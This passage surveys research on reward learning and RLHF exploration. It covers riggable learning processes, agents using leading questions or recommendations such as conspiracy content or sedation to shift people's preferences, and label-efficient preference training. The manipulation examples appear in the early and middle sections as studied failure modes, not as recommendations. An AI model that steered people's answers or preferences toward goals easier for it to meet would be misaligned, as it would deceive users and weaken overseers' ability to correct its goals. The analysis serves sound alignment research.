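In the beta-Bernoulli problem, the first answer moves the agent's mean belief about θ from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, with equal probability. The agent can't predict which way its belief will move, so it has no reason to ask in order to get a particular answer.

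An agent that can influence the human's answer may prefer an uninformative question if it doesn't correct for that influence. Suppose a leading version of the question makes the human answer 1 nine times in ten, whatever they prefer. The agent has learned to predict this, but it still updates its beliefs as if the question were neutral. Its mean belief then rises to 0.63 on average. For an arm with φ = 0.9, it expects a gain of 0.12 per step from the leading question and 0.067 from the neutral one. It therefore prefers the leading question, even though the answer contains no information about the human's preferences. An agent that accounted for the wording when updating its beliefs would expect no gain from the leading question.

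*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as "riggable" if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In the paper's example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker earns 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it gains by asking the mother, even if asking her carries a penalty of 1, because 9 is still more than 1. Yet judged by either goal alone, the child would do better to ask the father and avoid the penalty.

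An agent has an incentive to steer its learning when it can influence which goal it learns and some goals are easier to achieve than others. This incentive can remain even if the agent can't change the average of the goals it might learn. Suppose a coin flip decides which side an agent plays in a chess game, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the flip, the agent can arrange for its goal to be that the other side wins. Each side still has probability 1/2 of being the one it wants to win, but the agent can now achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

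Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the goal depends only on facts that the agent's actions can't change. Jeon and Van Roy's problem meets this condition because θ is fixed and answers depend only on θ.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the difference in a small grid where each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. One agent adopts the first answer it receives. The other's goal is fixed as whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The table shows each agent's score by that fixed goal.

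| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its reward | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Goes to ask the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the first agent avoids asking even though it knows what the answer would be. Until it asks, it gives each career a weight of 1/2, so it values the money at 5. Once it hears "doctor", it values the money at 0.

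The second agent has no reason to steer the human's answer, because its goal depends on what the human would have said under a default policy, not on what they actually say. But it has to estimate that hypothetical answer, and its designers have to define what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable. Preventing this steering may therefore make it harder for people to correct the agent's goal later.

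### Regret when preferences change

Preferences may also change without any influence from the agent. Suppose a patient's preference reverses once in 10,000 steps on average, and a single answer reveals the current one. Each question loses 1.8, and acting on an outdated preference loses 0.5 per step. An agent that asks every τ steps then loses about

1.8/τ + 0.5 × (τ/2)/10,000

per step. The best interval is about 270 steps, for a loss of 0.013 per step. Even this agent has linear regret against a comparator that always knows the current preference. An agent that gradually stops asking eventually loses 0.25 per step, because its information is wrong half the time.

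*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that can change a person's preferences. In one example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure earns −100 by his current preferences, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure earns +100 by his new ones. An agent that adds up rewards, judging each step by Bob's preferences at that step, gains by influencing him if the run lasts at least three steps.

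Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of preferences, where one action permanently changes the first into the second. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, an agent that maximises total reward in this way will cause the change whenever the horizon is long enough. A long horizon can make manipulation worthwhile for the same reason it can make a query worthwhile, because the agent has more steps in which to recover the initial loss.

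Giving an agent a short horizon doesn't reliably prevent manipulation. Clickbait increases a user's engagement today but reduces their trust in later recommendations, so an agent that optimizes only for the next step would use it, while one with a longer horizon might not.

When the agent can change a person's preferences, regret depends on which preferences are used to measure it. Suppose a patient initially values alertness at 0.6 and drowsiness at 0.2. After one dose of a sedative, they permanently value alertness at 0.3 and drowsiness at 0.9. The table compares two agents over ten steps, one that always keeps the patient alert and one that always gives the sedative.

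| Preferences that count | Total if always alert | Total if always sedated | Regret if always alert | Regret if always sedated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the patient has at each step | 6.0 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Those the patient had at the start | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Those the patient has at the end | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Here the ranking of the two agents reverses if only the patient's initial preferences count, whereas with fixed preferences the choice of comparator could not change the ranking.

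Initial preferences can also be an unsafe standard. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent learns his preferences, the agent will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. The agent could instead use the preferences he would have developed without it, but then it couldn't help him improve on them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing when judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

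"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for an agent that can influence a person's preferences, and finds that each either allows influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be useful. Its examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The paper assumes that the agent already knows every set of preferences the person could have and what would cause each change, so better exploration would not settle which preferences the agent should serve.

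## Exploration in training language models on preferences

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike the answers people compared.

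### One round of comparisons or many

Jeon and Van Roy object that this process is explore-then-exploit. Freedman and colleagues make the narrower criticism that traditional reward learning queries people on a fixed schedule.

The description fits offline RLHF, in which people compare only answers from the original model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) says that most existing implementations work this way. But some developers have long alternated between collecting comparisons and updating the model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with showing that it helps to update the model periodically and collect comparisons of its new answers. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) says that such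 methods typically use only a few rounds with large batches. It also notes that ChatGPT sometimes asks its users to choose between two answers, so feedback collection can continue after deployment.

These researchers' accounts of common practice don't establish how often any particular company collected new comparisons in 2025 or 2026. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind update their model after every 64 comparisons, but they present this as an experiment, not as how Google trains its released models.

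The theorem against explore-then-exploit is a weak argument for repeated rounds, because it assumes an exploration phase of fixed length. A better argument is that a language model's likely answers change as it learns, whereas a bandit's arms stay the same. Suppose the original model writes a certain style of answer once in 10,000 attempts. Among 200,000 pairs of its answers, only about 40 compare that style with another. If training makes the style so common that half of all answers have it, about 32 of the next 64 pairs will make that comparison. Those 64 pairs then provide almost as much information about the style as the original 200,000.

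### A bandit that offers two answers

Liu and colleagues treat preference training as a contextual dueling bandit. At each step, the model receives a prompt and offers two answers, and a person picks one. The prompt is the context because the best answer depends on it. The person sometimes picks the worse answer, as the noisy teachers do in the hidden-utility bandit. The regret at each step is the value of the best possible answer minus the average value of the two offered. If the best answer is worth 1 and the model offers answers worth 0.8 and 0.4, the regret is 0.4.

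Training a language model on preferences involves no unknown environment parameter φ. The model writes the answer itself, so the outcome is known before anyone judges it, and only the preference has to be learned. This resembles the earlier special case in which φ is known to be 1 for every arm.

As in other dueling bandits, every step includes a comparison, so the model usually has to decide only which answers to compare.

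Which two answers to show depends on who is judging them. A user of a chatbot has to read both answers, so both should be good. A paid annotator can read a poor answer without harm if the comparison is informative, and only the final model matters. Liu and colleagues tested both cases, using Thompson sampling to choose the first answer. When they chose the second answer the same way, the answers shown were better than under any other rule they tried. When they chose the second answer to make the result of the comparison as uncertain as possible given the learner's current beliefs, the final model improved faster.

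### Comparing the wrong pairs

Several recent algorithms use optimism to decide what to compare. Li and Yan show that the regret of some of them can grow linearly for an extremely long time. They define regret using the reward of the model's answers minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They call the weight on this penalty β, which is unrelated to a teacher's rationality.

The VPO algorithm draws both answers in each comparison from the current model. It favours reward estimates that fit the comparisons so far and would also let the model beat a fixed baseline by a wide margin. Suppose there are three possible answers, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. The model starts out equally likely to give each, and the baseline always gives A. With probability 4/9, neither answer in the first pair is A. That comparison gives no information about how A compares with the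 others, so the most optimistic estimate makes the baseline look as poor as possible by giving A the lowest possible reward. The model then almost stops giving A.

In an ordinary bandit, optimism corrects such mistakes because the agent tries the option it overrates and sees a low reward. Here the model keeps offering B and C, but comparing them gives it no information about A. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 0.16, the model loses at least 1/2 on every step from the second to about step e^(r/β)/2, where r is the highest possible reward. If r is 1, this period lasts about 11,000 steps for β = 0.1 and 240 million for β = 0.05. They report that the best β for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, was between 0.01 and 0.02, which would make the period longer than 10²¹ steps if r is again 1.

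An obvious fix is to compare each new answer with one from the original model. Li and Yan interpret two related algorithms, XPO and SELM, as doing this. The fix fails if the original model is poor. Suppose it nearly always gives an answer worth 0, while two rare answers are worth r and r − 2, both far above 0. Either one beats the usual answer almost every time, so the comparisons don't show which of the two is better. A direct comparison would favour the better one 88% of the time. This second result is weaker than the first, since it guarantees a loss of only 0.01 per step, with probability 1/64, and for a period that is longer the rarer the good answers are.

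Li and Yan's own scheme lets the baseline move. At each step, the person compares an answer from the current model with one from the previous version, and the algorithm measures optimism against the latest model. As the model improves, so does the standard of comparison. They prove that regret grows no faster than

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

up to factors that are polynomial in the number of answers, the highest reward and log T, provided the original model does not disagree too strongly with human preferences. The exponent is 1/2 when β = 0, 0.505 when β = 0.02 and 2/3 when β = 1. Earlier bounds for optimistic algorithms had √T for every β, but their constants grow exponentially with r/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor always requires a slower rate in T.

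The proof covers a bandit without prompts, and the general bound contains A²√T, where A is the number of possible answers. With all other constants set to 1, this is lower than the trivial bound of T only after A⁴ comparisons, which is 100 million for 100 answers. A language model can write vastly more than 100 answers, so the result is more useful for choosing which pairs to compare than for estimating how many labels a developer needs. Liu and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the warning because XPO slightly outperformed passive sampling with their smallest model but not with larger ones. They did not test whether Li and Yan's explanation accounts for this pattern.

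### How many labels exploration saves

The first large reductions in the number of preference judgments needed date from 2024. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had Gemini Nano, a small Google model, write 100 answers to each prompt, and compared several ways of choosing which two to have judged. They trained only a reward model and left the language model unchanged. At test time, the system wrote another 100 answers and returned the one with the highest predicted reward.

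The best method tested was double Thompson sampling. It keeps ten versions of the reward model's final layers, picks one at random and takes the answer that version scores highest, then repeats this until it gets a different second answer. It matched the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many. A rule that always chose the pair whose comparison was most uncertain did well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept refining its estimates of poor answers.

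Liu and colleagues also trained the language model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, and needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as passive online training. When they reproduced a system like Dwaracherla and colleagues', it stopped improving once the reward model converged, because the answers still came from an unchanged language model.

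Asghari and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts on subjects from coding to reading comprehension. For each prompt, the model generates 16 answers, which form 120 pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair the judge will choose, and the algorithm sends the judge the pair for which their predictions differ most.

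This separates uncertainty that more judgements can reduce from randomness in the judgements themselves. If all hundred networks give the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, there is nothing to learn from the pair. If half give it 90% and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but one judgement yields 0.37 nats of information about which half is right. When the prompt asked whether a remark about water intake was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment," and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

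Asghari and colleagues call this rule information-directed, but unlike information-directed sampling, it ignores how much reward is lost by choosing a pair. This makes it better suited to paid annotators than to users. It is also close to the rule that did poorly in 2024. It probably succeeds here partly because the language model now improves during training, so most of the answers it is uncertain about are worth learning about.

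In earlier online methods, the language model's performance rose and then collapsed. Each comparison produces equal and opposite training signals, which make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive amount to both signals, so 0.20 and −0.20 might become 0.25 and −0.15. With this change, performance no longer collapsed.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

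| Study | What learns | Judge | Baseline | Reduction in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model for Gemini Nano | Simulated, based on Gemini Pro | Passive choice of pairs | About 10-fold |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia, 1 to 6.9 billion parameters | Simulated by another reward model | Passive online training | 2- to 5-fold |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Simulated, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Offline RLHF | More than 10-fold |

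The saving in the last figure comes from both exploration and judging the updated model's answers, because the baseline is offline. Asghari and colleagues show that online training without active exploration already does much better than offline training, but they give no multiple for exploration alone. The saving also requires extra computation, because the model writes about 32 answers for every label it receives.

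A more serious limitation is that all three studies used a program as the judge in their main experiments. Asghari and colleagues argue that because their judge is much larger than the model it trains, its choices may be as hard to predict as a person's. Dwaracherla and colleagues' judge matched human choices in only about 75% of held-out comparisons. The same judge also scores the finished model, so a method that quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors would also look efficient. A test with people as the final judges would show how much of the saving carries over.

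Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected by their method would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold saving. The projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as they had prompts, and assumes that each method's win rate approaches 100% as a power of the number of labels. It depends heavily on the fitted curve. For the saving to grow from the measured 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent for their method must be about 2.2 times the offline one. If it were 1.8 times, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

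### A few questions for one user

These methods learn a population's preferences from many thousands of comparisons, which is too many to ask of one person. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and helps a user choose among 20 to 40 answers it has already written. The method, UserAlign, describes each answer by a list of features and assumes that the user's preference is a weighted sum of them. It asks the user to compare the answer that currently looks best with the one that could plausibly beat it by the most. Unlike the other methods, it stops asking when that possible improvement is small enough.

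A version that allows for user mistakes has a guarantee but learns slowly. With 64 features and preferences scaled as in the paper's two-dimensional illustration, its formula can't rule out any preference until the user has made more than 200 comparisons. UserAlign instead treats every choice as free of error, so each one immediately excludes all preferences that contradict it. An error-free choice reveals only which answer is better, not by how much, but that may be enough to find the best of 20 answers. If no preference fits all the user's choices, the method stops and returns its current best guess. Pădurean and colleagues report that UserAlign works with a few questions for both simulated and real users.

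### Agents that use tools

When a language model runs programs, searches the web or sends messages, the results of its actions aren't known in advance, so φ is unknown again. Dueling posterior sampling, described earlier, learns both the environment and the preferences from comparisons of whole runs, but it doesn't use language models. Asghari and colleagues list AI agents as future work and suggest using Marklund and Van Roy's method of separating what people value from what they expect to happen next, though an agent would still have to learn what its tools do.

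Comparisons alone may not be enough. For example, a coding assistant might have to choose between editing a faulty program and leaving it alone. Editing fixes the fault with probability p and otherwise breaks something else. The user values a fixed program at 1, the program with its current fault at v, and a newly broken program at 0. Editing is therefore better on average if p is greater than v.

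The assistant can learn p by trying edits on a copy of the program, without asking anyone. Knowing p also lets it judge whether a question is worth asking. If every v between 0 and 1 is equally likely, knowing v exactly would add 0.125 to the expected reward when p = 0.5, but only 0.005 when p = 0.9.

Suppose a developer trains the assistant as a dueling bandit with two options, editing the program and leaving it alone, and the user compares the results of one run of each. A user who makes no mistakes prefers the edited program whenever the edit worked, which happens with probability p regardless of v. If p = 0.6 and v = 0.8, editing wins 60% of the comparisons, so the assistant learns to edit, even though the average reward is 0.6 for editing and 0.8 for leaving the program alone. More comparisons of this kind would make the assistant more confident in the wrong choice.

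The assistant could instead ask whether the user would accept a 60% chance of a fix and a 40% chance of new damage. This user would rightly refuse. But the assistant can ask that question only if it already knows how often its edits work.
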